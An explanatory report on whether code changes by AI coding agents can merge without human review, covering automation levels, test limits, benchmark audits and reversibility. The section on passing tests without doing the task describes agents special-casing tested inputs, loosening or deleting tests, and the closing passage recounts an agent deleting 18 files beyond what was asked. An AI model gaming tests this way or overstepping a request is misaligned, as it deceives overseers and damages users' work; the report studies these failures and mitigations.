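# How closely software engineering meets the conditions for full automation by AI agents

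## What full automation requires and how a code change is approved

Coding agents are AI systems that edit a codebase, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction from a person. Software teams already had a routine for accepting changes before these agents arrived. The author proposes an edit, a machine tests it, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main version of the program. Agents can now write the edit and machines run the tests, so review is the step that still takes a person's time on every change. People disagree about whether teams can safely drop it.

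The case for dropping human approval draws on the experience of airlines and lenders, which have for decades let software make small decisions without a person approving each one. A code change looks similar because tests check it within minutes, version control (software that records every earlier state of the code) makes it easy to undo, and it touches a limited number of lines.

### Acting after approval and acting alone

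A decision is fully automated when a system makes it and carries it out without a person approving that instance. People may still write the rules beforehand and monitor the aggregate results afterwards.

The idea that automation comes in degrees goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer might share control of an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors, and proposed ten levels of automation. At the low levels, the computer only offers options. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person time to stop the action it has selected, and otherwise goes ahead. From level seven upwards, it does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards.

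The dividing line for full automation is between level five, where the system acts only if a person approves, and level six, where it acts unless a person vetoes the action. Level six is arguable, because a veto is a real check if the person has enough time to use it. But the lack of a veto is weak evidence of approval, since the action also goes ahead if the operator is asleep.

The scale doesn't prescribe how automated a given job should be. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later book, explains that he and Verplank introduced the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as design guidance. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) makes a more fundamental objection, that a single scale running from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. He would measure the two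 separately and aim for high levels of both. In software, for example, a team that stops approving each change but keeps strict tests, narrow permissions for the agent and a quick way to switch it off has given up one form of control but may have kept most of the others.

### Where the conditions come from

The "classic conditions" for full automation (fast feedback, reversibility and bounded effects) are a synthesis, mostly of two sources that were each about something slightly different. No single author lists all three as the requirements.

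One source is a management article, *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (Davenport and Harris, 2005, MIT Sloan Management Review), which contrasted a new generation of business software with the "decision support" tools of the 1970s. Those tools needed skilled users, who then had to carry out the decision in another program. The newer systems were part of the normal flow of work and made decisions by applying codified rules to data. Davenport's CIO column *Decision Evolution* traced such systems back to the airlines' seat-pricing systems of the early 1980s. He and Harris found them mainly where firms had to decide often and very fast, in well-structured fields whose deciding factors people already understood. Firms aimed for what Davenport called "no touch" processing, but some exceptions to the rules still went to people, according to *"no touch" service* (2005), a blog post summarising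 the article. The conditions of speed and small individual decisions come from Davenport and Harris's article, which reported where firms had automated but did not test where they could do so safely.

The other source, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), provides a 21-item rubric for judging which tasks suit machine learning. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer, sets out the eight main criteria. Two bear directly on approval: the task gives clear feedback against definable goals, and it tolerates error, so nobody needs a provably correct answer. The other six are well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge, no need for a detailed explanation, a pattern that doesn't shift quickly, and no physical dexterity. The rubric is for judging what a machine can learn to do, not whether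 someone should approve what it does. Its "clear feedback" is a metric to train on, and the phrase doesn't require it to arrive quickly.

Reversibility and bounded effects enter through tolerance for error. A task tolerates errors if people can cancel them cheaply, or if no single error costs much to begin with. A little algebra shows how the conditions fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong one by the time someone has stopped and repaired it, *d* the share of wrong decisions that an approver would catch, and *c* the cost of asking for approval, delay included. Approval then pays for itself when

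*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

All three classic conditions reduce *L*, the average damage from an error. Fast feedback shortens the time an error has to do damage, reversibility allows some of the damage to be undone, and bounded effects limit the rest. None of them limits how often the system is wrong, so they amount to a claim that the error rate hardly matters if *L* is low enough. Because *L* is an average, it is also a poor guide wherever one decision in ten thousand can do vastly more damage than the usual one.

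Card payments are the familiar example. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank. The bank's software checks the available funds, scores the purchase for signs of fraud, and approves or declines it within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at it. *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice, 2017) lists fraud detection among the established uses of machine learning and notes that these programs can train on hundreds of millions of examples. The price of the purchase and the card's limit cap the loss from a mistake. The bank can refund a fraudulent charge, and a shopper it wrongly declines can usually pay another way.

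Card payments meet the feedback condition less well. The bank often learns that a purchase was fraudulent only when the cardholder reads a statement, perhaps weeks later. The volume of purchases makes up for this delay, because staff can compare scores with outcomes across millions of similar purchases and adjust the threshold. Card payments therefore also depend on decisions being similar enough for past error rates to predict future ones, a condition the usual three leave out. Davenport and Harris included it when they described well-structured fields with well-understood factors, but the shorthand omits it. Code changes resemble one another much less than card purchases do.

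All this concerns single decisions, not whole jobs. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, applied the rubric to 18,156 work tasks from a database of occupations and found that most occupations include some suitable tasks but few are fully automatable. A team could hand over every decision to accept a code change and still employ programmers to decide what the software should do.

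### One bug fix, from request to revert

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects any postcode with a space at the end. An employee describes the fault in an issue, a ticket attached to the project's repository (where the code and its history are kept), and assigns the issue to an agent.

How the agent gets its task depends on the product. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes GitHub Copilot as a pipeline that starts when a maintainer assigns it an issue. Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks through a chat or web interface. Developers call OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from an editor, a terminal or another program.

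The agent finds the line that checks the postcode, changes it to strip spaces first, adds a test for a postcode with a trailing space, and runs the tests. It makes most of the small choices along the way. Economic researchers at Anthropic found that in sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people make about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

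The agent then opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits to be checked before they join the main version. The pull request shows the diff, the exact lines that the change adds and removes. Here the diff replaces one line and adds a few more for the new test. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. A few minutes later the checks pass, which means that the program still does whatever the existing tests cover.

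The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change before it is merged. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces a real exchange in which Copilot submitted a pull request with a detailed description, a human reviewer commented on it, and the agent made a follow-up edit and replied. In the shop example, the reviewer might ask whether the account page has the same fault. The agent then fixes that page too, and the reviewer approves the change. Some teams let another model approve the change instead of a person, which counts as an agent approval if it satisfies the repository's rules.

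Merging adds the pull request's changes to the main version of the code. A person can merge it manually, or the team can turn on auto-merge, a setting on the code-hosting site GitHub that merges a pull request once it has the required checks and approvals. Those requirements may or may not include approval by a human. Deployment then makes the new version available to customers. Some firms deploy automatically after every merge, so the merge is the last chance to object. Others require a separate sign-off for releases.

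A day later, the new line turns out to strip every space, including the one in the middle of the postcode, and the courier's system rejects the labels. A programmer can undo the change in two ways, though the rejected labels will still need reprinting. A rollback puts the earlier version of the running software back into service, which stops the fault for customers. A revert is a new change that cancels the faulty one in the code, so that the next deployment doesn't bring it back.

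A person could have approved each command as the agent worked, the pull request, or the release. For a code change, full automation means that nobody approved the change itself before it merged and went into service. The employee who filed the issue doesn't count as an approver, because she asked for the complaints to stop but never saw the line of code intended to fix the problem.

A merge is harder to classify when somebody clicks "merge" without reading the code, since the click is formally a human decision. For counting purposes, an unreviewed merge is one with no recorded human review, whether a person or a program clicked the button. This definition can miss real reviews. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open them through the account of the developer who launched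 them. That developer then appears as the author of code she did not write, and she may study the diff line by line before merging it without leaving any record of a review.

### The argument for dropping approval

Set out as premises, the argument is short.

1. Decisions with fast feedback, reversibility and bounded effects can run without approval.
2. Code changes have fast feedback, reversibility and bounded effects.
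3. So code changes can run without approval.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the general rule about decisions is less well supported than its familiarity suggests. Davenport and Harris reported what firms had done, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell reported what machines could learn, but neither pair showed that these properties are enough. Card payments do satisfy the rule, helped by enormous repetition and a long record of measured errors.

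The claim about code is factual, but it is unclear whether it covers all code changes or only most of them. It is false for all changes, because a single change that wipes customer records is a counterexample. If it covers only most changes, then so does the conclusion, and a team needs a way to identify the exceptions before merging. A person or a system has to make that judgement for each change, and much of the practical dispute about review is over whether this can be done reliably and with little effort.

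Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that human approval also needs justification. In the inequality above, approval is worth little if *d* is small. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything adds delay and catches almost nothing, so a team would lose little by dropping that review, even where an error would do serious damage. Dropping approval requires evidence that the damage stays small, but keeping it also requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

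People who make the argument often also make a weaker claim, that software engineering comes closer to meeting the conditions than other kinds of work do. This is much easier to believe, but it justifies much less, because the field that comes closest may still not meet them. A firm can use the comparison to decide where to experiment first.

### What Anthropic measured

The most direct evidence on the weaker claim is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Miles McCain and colleagues. They took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that outside developers use to build on the company's Claude models. A tool call is one action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they had Claude identify the field of work, any signs of human involvement,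 and whether the action was reversible, and score risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. McCain and colleagues think software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code and see whether it works. They suggest that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

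These figures support the weaker claim less than they first seem to. The 0.8% covers all fields together, so it can't show that actions in software are easier to reverse than actions in, say, accounting. The 50% shows where people use agents, and programmers had a head start because they were the first to build these tools at scale. Counting each action separately also makes software work look more reversible than it is. An agent might edit files forty times for one fix and deploy it once. The edits are easy to reverse, and they far outnumber the one action that reaches customers. Anthropic notes that long sequences of file edits are over-represented in the sample. When its researchers grouped similar actions, deploying bug fixes and patches to live web applications, the last step of an ordinary bug fix, was among the higher-risk groups. Its average risk score was 3.6, the same as for responding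 to fire emergencies, though the scores are only good for rough comparison.

The data also come from one vendor, in late 2025 and early 2026, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real work. The 73% is best read as an upper bound, because a manual check found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

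The same researchers also studied approval in Claude Code, where by default the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, these users were moving from level five to level six, from granting permission to watching for trouble. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the data fit it. The data don't directly show how changes are approved for merging, because a session that ran without any approvals may still end in a pull request that a colleague reads.

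On the public interface, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This result doesn't fit the classic conditions well. If firms handed over the smallest and most checkable decisions first, the simplest tasks should have less human involvement than the most complex. McCain and colleagues offer two likely reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when there are very many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. On either explanation, people are approving less out of convenience and habit.

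### AIDev, the dataset behind most of the evidence

Tool calls show little about what happens to a change after an agent submits it. To study that, many researchers have used AIDev, a public dataset that Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, across 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. Li and colleagues identified the agents' work by dedicated accounts, labels that the products attach, and traces in the record of each edit.

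Most studies use a smaller part of it, made up of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. GitHub users star repositories to bookmark them, so stars are a rough sign of popularity. For this subset, the dataset also includes reviews, comments, diffs and timelines. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 8,106 of these pull requests (almost a quarter) as bug fixes, like the one in the shop, and 14,450 as new features.

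Codex wrote 21,799 of the subset's pull requests, about 65%, and Claude Code wrote only 459, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Codex's share was even larger in an earlier release, where *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) counted 411,621 Codex pull requests out of 456,535. OpenAI had released Codex only on 16 May 2025, so averages over AIDev mostly describe Codex in its first months.

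The data is also old for this field. The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, before any of the models that lead in October 2026 existed. Researchers still use it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) draws its 465 pull requests from AIDev and warns that its findings don't extend to private or legacy code. The age of the data doesn't bias the results in one obvious direction. Newer models make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give them larger tasks, so the current failure rate could be higher or lower than the rate from early 2025.

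## What automated tests can and cannot confirm

Of the three classic conditions, software seems to meet fast feedback most easily, mainly because of automated tests. These tests usually finish in minutes and give a plain pass or fail, and few other professions have such a check for their everyday work. But a test checks only what its author thought to check, so a change can pass every test and still be wrong.

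### How a test works

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger one on a given input and compares the output with the expected output. For the shop's checkout page, a test might enter the postcode "SW1A 1AA" and fail if the page rejects it. Some tests, like this one, cover a single function. Others run several parts of the system together, or send it heavy traffic to check whether it keeps up (a load test). All of a project's tests together are called its test suite.

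Even a tiny program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers instead test some typical inputs and a few awkward ones, and assume that the program behaves similarly on the rest.

For the postcode bug, a careful agent might begin by writing a test that enters "SW1A 1AA" with a trailing space and checks that the page accepts it. The test fails, which confirms that the agent has reproduced the fault. The agent then edits the line that checks postcodes and runs the whole suite. A test for the account page might now fail because that page uses the same line. The failure message gives the file, the line number, and the expected and actual outputs, so the agent can revise its edit and rerun the tests. It may repeat this cycle five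 or ten times in a few minutes without supervision.

*Programming Is Real Engineering, And AI Proves It*, an essay by a programmer who started in 1997, compares the way agents write software to bumper bowling, in which rails keep the ball out of the gutter. Agents run into failed builds, failed tests and error messages, and end up with a good result. The essay credits these rails as much as anything else for that result, and predicts that agents will do worse in fields that can't build as many of them. It adds that people work the same way. The programmer says he is not naturally attentive to detail, so he puts each detail into a test to avoid having to remember it.

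### The case for code as a verifiable domain

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the best predictor of whether AI will master a task is whether a machine can verify the result, because a model can then practise (quoted in Willison, 2025). Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each one. Code in a repository fits these requirements well because a computer can restore the original files in seconds, run thousands of copies at once, and score each attempt by running the tests.

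*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a few seconds to check, while a short essay full of doubtful factual claims can take longer to check than it took to write. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by first writing an answer key or a set of test cases. Programmers have written test cases for their code for decades.

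Wei gives the example of Instagram's code, which took engineers years to write but which anyone can check by opening the site. Opening the site shows whether the photos load, but it is a much less reliable way to tell whether the site leaks private messages or will fail when a million more people sign up. Those are the faults a firm would most want to catch before merging the code.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar distinction in *How to fully automate software engineering*, although they are optimistic about automation. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that better environments are what agents lack. They say an agent is easy to grade if a comprehensive test suite already exists and the only question is whether the pull request passes it. Grading is far harder when a customer has only a vague idea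 of what he wants, or when the grader must judge whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether the agent has avoided a decision that will be hard to reverse. They conclude that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and also one of the last.

### Training a model and shipping a change

These arguments are mostly about what models can learn. Even if they are correct, a change that has passed its tests may still be unsafe to merge without anyone reading it, although people often cite them as evidence that it is safe.

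Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at various fixes, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The tests pass all the right ones and catch 24 of the wrong ones, so 76 attempts pass, 6 of them wrongly. This is quite a good training signal, because about 92% of the rewards are deserved, failed attempts use only computing time, and the model improves on average. But if a team merges the same 76 changes into a live product, about 8% of them are faulty, and the team can't undo the effects on customers by resetting and trying again.

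The relevant *p* in the inequality for when approval is worthwhile (*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*) is therefore 8%, the error rate among changes that have already passed the tests. The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, also applies only to the six faults that the tests missed. Those faults may be hard for a reviewer to spot too, or they may be obvious to a person but impossible to express in a test. One reasonable argument for dropping review is that the team should put its effort into better tests instead. If the suite caught 29 of the 30 wrong changes, only 1 in 71 passing changes would be faulty, and a reviewer would have to read many diffs to find it.

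That reply works best where the team knows what the program should do but hasn't written enough tests. It works less well where nobody has decided what the program should do, or where the person who knows isn't involved.

### Every test passes and the change is wrong

The shop's postcode fix, which also removed the space in the middle, passed all three of the suite's relevant tests.

| Input | Expected result | Actual result | Test |
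|---|---|---|---|
| "SW1A 1AA" | accepted | accepted | pass |
| "SW1A" | rejected | rejected | pass |
| "SW1A 1AA" with a trailing space | accepted | accepted | pass |

The shop's own postcode check treats the space in the middle as optional, so it accepts "SW1A1AA". None of the tests covers the text that the page saves and sends to the courier.

A more thorough agent might have added a test for the saved text, but it would have needed an expected output, and the easiest source is the program itself. If the agent runs its new code and copies the result, "SW1A1AA", into the test, the test will pass. This makes the problem worse, because the test will fail when someone later restores the space. To write a correct test, the agent has to know that the courier requires the space. That requirement may be in the courier's documentation, or someone in the warehouse may remember it.

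Computer scientists call this the test-oracle problem. An oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for a test to compare against. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs have no practical oracle, often because people wrote them to find out the answer. A test can instead check a general property, such as whether cleaning a postcode twice gives the same result as cleaning it once, or compare the new version's output with the old version's. These checks help, but code that strips every space from a postcode would pass the first. The second would reveal the lost space, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference was a fault or the intended fix.

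When the same agent writes a change and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. This happens to human programmers too, which is one reason teams have someone else read the change. Older tests offer some protection because other people wrote them earlier for other reasons. But they cover what the program already did, and a bug fix or new feature is supposed to change that. The tests are therefore most independent on the parts of the program that the agent isn't trying to change.

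Most automated tests can't confirm that a change made a program faster. They compare outputs, and a faster function should return the same output as a slow one, so the tests will pass whether the change doubles the speed, halves it or has no effect. A team that merges a performance fix because the tests passed knows that the fix probably broke nothing, but doesn't know whether it worked. To find out, someone has to time both versions on realistic data and hardware.

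### Checking a program and deciding what it should do

In *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, the software engineer Michael Timbs argues that compilers, tests and even mathematical proofs can establish that a program does what its specification says, but not that the specification describes what anyone needs. He says people who call code verifiable confuse the two, and that the difficulty of engineering lies in deciding what code should exist.

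In one of his examples, a product manager asks that users be able to save their work. Unless the manager has already decided, the engineer has to decide what happens if the connection drops halfway through a save, whether the program tries again and for how long, and which version to keep if two people edit the same document. An agent given the same request also has to make these choices, and if it writes the tests, it will test for whatever it chose.

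Timbs accepts that writing a fuller specification and testing against it helps. But he thinks that anyone who could write down all the rules, limits and trade-offs has already done the hard part, and that programmers normally learn what the specification should be by building the software and running into problems.

Meir Lehman drew a distinction in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) that suggests how far this objection reaches. At one extreme he put programs that a specification defines completely, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such a program is correct if it meets the specification, and it stays correct. At the other extreme he put programs embedded in a human activity, which have to suit a world that keeps changing, partly because people use the program. The checkout page is one of these. If the courier started requiring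 the middle space a year after the programmers wrote the tests, the page would be wrong even though nobody had changed it.

Much of what agents change lies between these extremes. A program that decides whose benefits to stop can contain a function that sorts a list, and a team could reasonably trust the function's tests much more than the program's. Timbs's argument is strongest for new features, where the request leaves most choices open. It is weaker for a bug fix whose report describes the right behaviour, and weaker still for a routine update that should leave behaviour unchanged.

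His argument also doesn't show that someone has to approve each change. A person who reads the postcode diff won't notice the courier problem unless she knows the courier's rule. If the difficult part is deciding what the program should do, people might contribute more by writing a better issue at the start or trying out the finished page than by reading the code. Timbs makes a good case that people need to be involved somewhere, but the case for code review depends on whether reviewers know things that the tests don't check.

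### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) offers some direct evidence on what automated tests can confirm. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an agent receives the issue and the codebase as it stood at the time, and its change counts as a solution if it passes a set of tests.

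METR recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide what a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 issues, mixed with 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. For each one, they said whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

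The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, which shows how much reviewers differ. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

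METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which inconveniences later programmers but doesn't immediately harm users. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests, and merging them without review would have let those faults through. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

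The figure of one half is probably higher than a team would see today. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally can, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR was lenient in telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

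The benchmark is also easier than ordinary work in one way. Its tests come from people who had already solved the problem, so they check for behaviour that someone has established as correct. An agent fixing a new bug usually has only the existing test suite and any tests it writes itself.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the result was significant only at the 10% level and largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best when released.

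### Tests that reject good code and tests that accept bad code

OpenAI has audited the tests in two of the main coding benchmarks and found serious faults in both. The audits grouped together two opposite kinds of fault. Some tests reject correct code, for example because they require a function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others accept incorrect code because they check too little. Both faults make a benchmark less accurate, but for a team that wants to merge code without review, rejecting correct code wastes time, while accepting incorrect code lets errors into the product.

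The Decoder reported on the earlier audit, of SWE-bench Verified, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

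This complicates METR's result slightly, because METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked the assumption on 31 failing changes and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure. But OpenAI asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular solution was good enough for a maintainer to merge. If METR missed some good changes, the true gap between tests and maintainers is a little smaller than 24 points.

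OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. Some tasks had overly strict tests, and others had instructions that were misleading or left out something the tests required.

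Low-coverage tests are the fault that matters most for unreviewed merging, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the biggest disagreement between the two groups. The true share could be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too easy produces few failures. The engineers never saw the other 445 tasks.

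Leading models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to 80.3% in eight months, which is good evidence that models improve quickly on tasks with tests. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests could account for most of those passes.

None of these figures applies directly to a company's own test suite, because the benchmarks grade every possible solution with tests that programmers wrote to confirm one particular change. A firm that writes its tests with agents in mind could do better, but many firms have old code with hardly any tests and would do worse.

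### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests can miss errors by accident, but an agent that works until the tests pass can also end up exploiting their gaps. Instead of fixing the program, it can add a line that returns the expected answer for the tested input, loosen the comparison, or delete the test. Anthropic reported in a 2025 system card that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, sometimes wrote special cases to satisfy tests instead of a general solution.

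Training can encourage this. In the example with 100 attempts, the six wrong changes that passed earned the same reward as the right ones, so the model learned a little from each about what the tests don't detect. Timbs expects a model rewarded for passing tests to find the shortest way to pass them. His example is a line of code that makes the reported fault disappear, without failing any test, by making an exception for a single customer, number 543.

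Teams can fairly easily stop the agent from editing existing tests, keep some tests where the agent can't see them, and flag any pull request that removes a test. These measures deal with crude attempts to game the tests. They do less about a fix that is merely too narrow, because an honest programmer who understood the problem poorly might write the same line.

### Faults that take months to appear

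Some faults are hard to catch in minutes because they do no harm until much later. Poorly structured code, for example, can pass every test on the day it merges and then make each later change slower and riskier.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this with a benchmark built at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba. It used 100 pairs of versions from 68 real projects. The versions in each pair were on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart, and agents developed the earlier one with the aim of passing the later one's tests. An "architect" agent looks at which tests fail and writes up to five requirements in plain language, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this up to 20 times, with each round building on the code from the previous one and no human review in between.

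After each round, the benchmark calculates how much of the gap the agents have closed. If the starting version passes 100 tests, the target passes 200 and the current version passes 150, the score *a* is 0.5. If the current version passes fewer tests than the starting one, the score is negative, down to −1 when nothing that used to pass still does. The overall score is a weighted average across rounds,

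*e* = Σ γ<sup>i</sup>*a*<sub>i</sub> / Σ γ<sup>i</sup>,

where *i* is the number of the round. With γ above 1, later rounds count for more, so an agent that makes quick progress and then gets stuck in its own code scores lower than one that starts slowly and keeps improving.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Most avoided regressions (changes that make a previously passing test fail) in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. But newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 improved by much more than earlier generations had.

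In a blog post about the benchmark, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, quoted a summary that said the agents "failed spectacularly". He also acknowledged that some of the latest systems had done better. The summary gave too little weight to this steep improvement, since the weakest results came from models that few teams would now choose.

This benchmark counts a regression only when a test detects it. A team with those tests in its continuous integration would have seen the failure and could have blocked the merge. The regression figures show that agents often break things when they work on the same code for a long time. They don't measure how often the breakage gets past a good suite, so they aren't evidence against tests.

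Another of the benchmark's findings is closer to the worry about slow damage. Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with the human version on problems where the models' code had passed the tests. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the human programmers on surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, a crude formula that takes account of how complicated the code's logic is.

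Faults in running systems can stay hidden just as long, as in the large Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which receive traffic for services such as Outlook. According to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the update spread around the world over several weeks under the company's normal precautions and ran for more than three months without causing trouble.

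The fix contained a defect that appeared only under unusual load. Tasks queued for a shared resource, and if enough queued at once, the server stopped responding. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three things that coincided on 12 November: maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The company considers that combination within normal operating limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded them too. More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Because the faulty change was months old, Microsoft's usual tools for reversing an update couldn't remove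 it quickly.

The outage of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and some British hospitals cancelled operations. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites one estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

Microsoft had run load tests, but its labs mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the queueing was worse on newer machines with more cores. The tests also used different traffic from the real service. Their results were quick and correct for the lab's machines, but Microsoft needed results for the machines its customers were using.

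The outage shows that feedback on a change can take more than three months to arrive, even at a company with load tests and a gradual release process. It is not evidence that agents write worse code than people. Microsoft's first public statement described "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that the company confirmed that AI agents were not involved.

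A reviewer might not have done better. A queue that causes trouble only on many-core machines at peak traffic is very hard to see in a diff, and someone would have needed to ask which machines the lab was using. One famous outage also doesn't show how common such faults are, since people investigate disasters and seldom write about the fixes that worked. Millions of similar purchases make up for slow feedback on card payments, but Microsoft had only one gateway fix. It could learn very little from three quiet months about what would happen on a busy day with some of its servers missing.

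## Undoing a code change and undoing its effects

Slow feedback would matter less if a team could completely undo a change once it noticed the fault. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so the team can restore the version from before the change. But restoring the code doesn't undo what the faulty version may have done while it was running, such as saving orders, sending emails and charging cards.

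### How a revert works

Git, the version control system that most teams use, stores a project's history as a chain of commits. A commit is a saved state of all the project's files, with the author's name, the time and a link to the previous commit. A programmer can restore last Tuesday's code exactly.

A revert adds to this history without erasing any of it. Git compares the faulty commit with the one before it, computes the opposite edit and saves that as a new commit. If the faulty commit changed one line, the revert restores the old line and keeps other people's later changes.

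Reverting a faulty commit is easy as long as nothing else depends on it. Suppose the shop's postcode fix had added a small function for cleaning postcodes, and over the next two weeks the account page, the gift-card form and the courier labels all came to use it. If someone had also edited the function, Git would report a conflict, and a person would have to decide which lines to keep. Otherwise, Git would remove the function without warning and break all three features. Tests would probably catch a missing function, but they are less likely to catch a feature that still runs and gives slightly different results. Once enough code depends on the commit, writing a new correction becomes safer than reverting.

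With agents, a team reaches that point sooner because it merges more changes before anyone notices a fault. If a fault is found after two days, a team that merges 5 changes a day will have made about 10 later changes, and one that merges 50 a day will have made about 100. Someone has to check these changes, though most will be unrelated to the fault.

Git also can't restore work that nobody committed. After more than an hour without a commit, a programmer who blogs as "observer" asked the coding agent Cursor to remove some outdated functions. Cursor also removed every file that used them and every file that used those files, 18 in all. Piecing the files back together took two hours.

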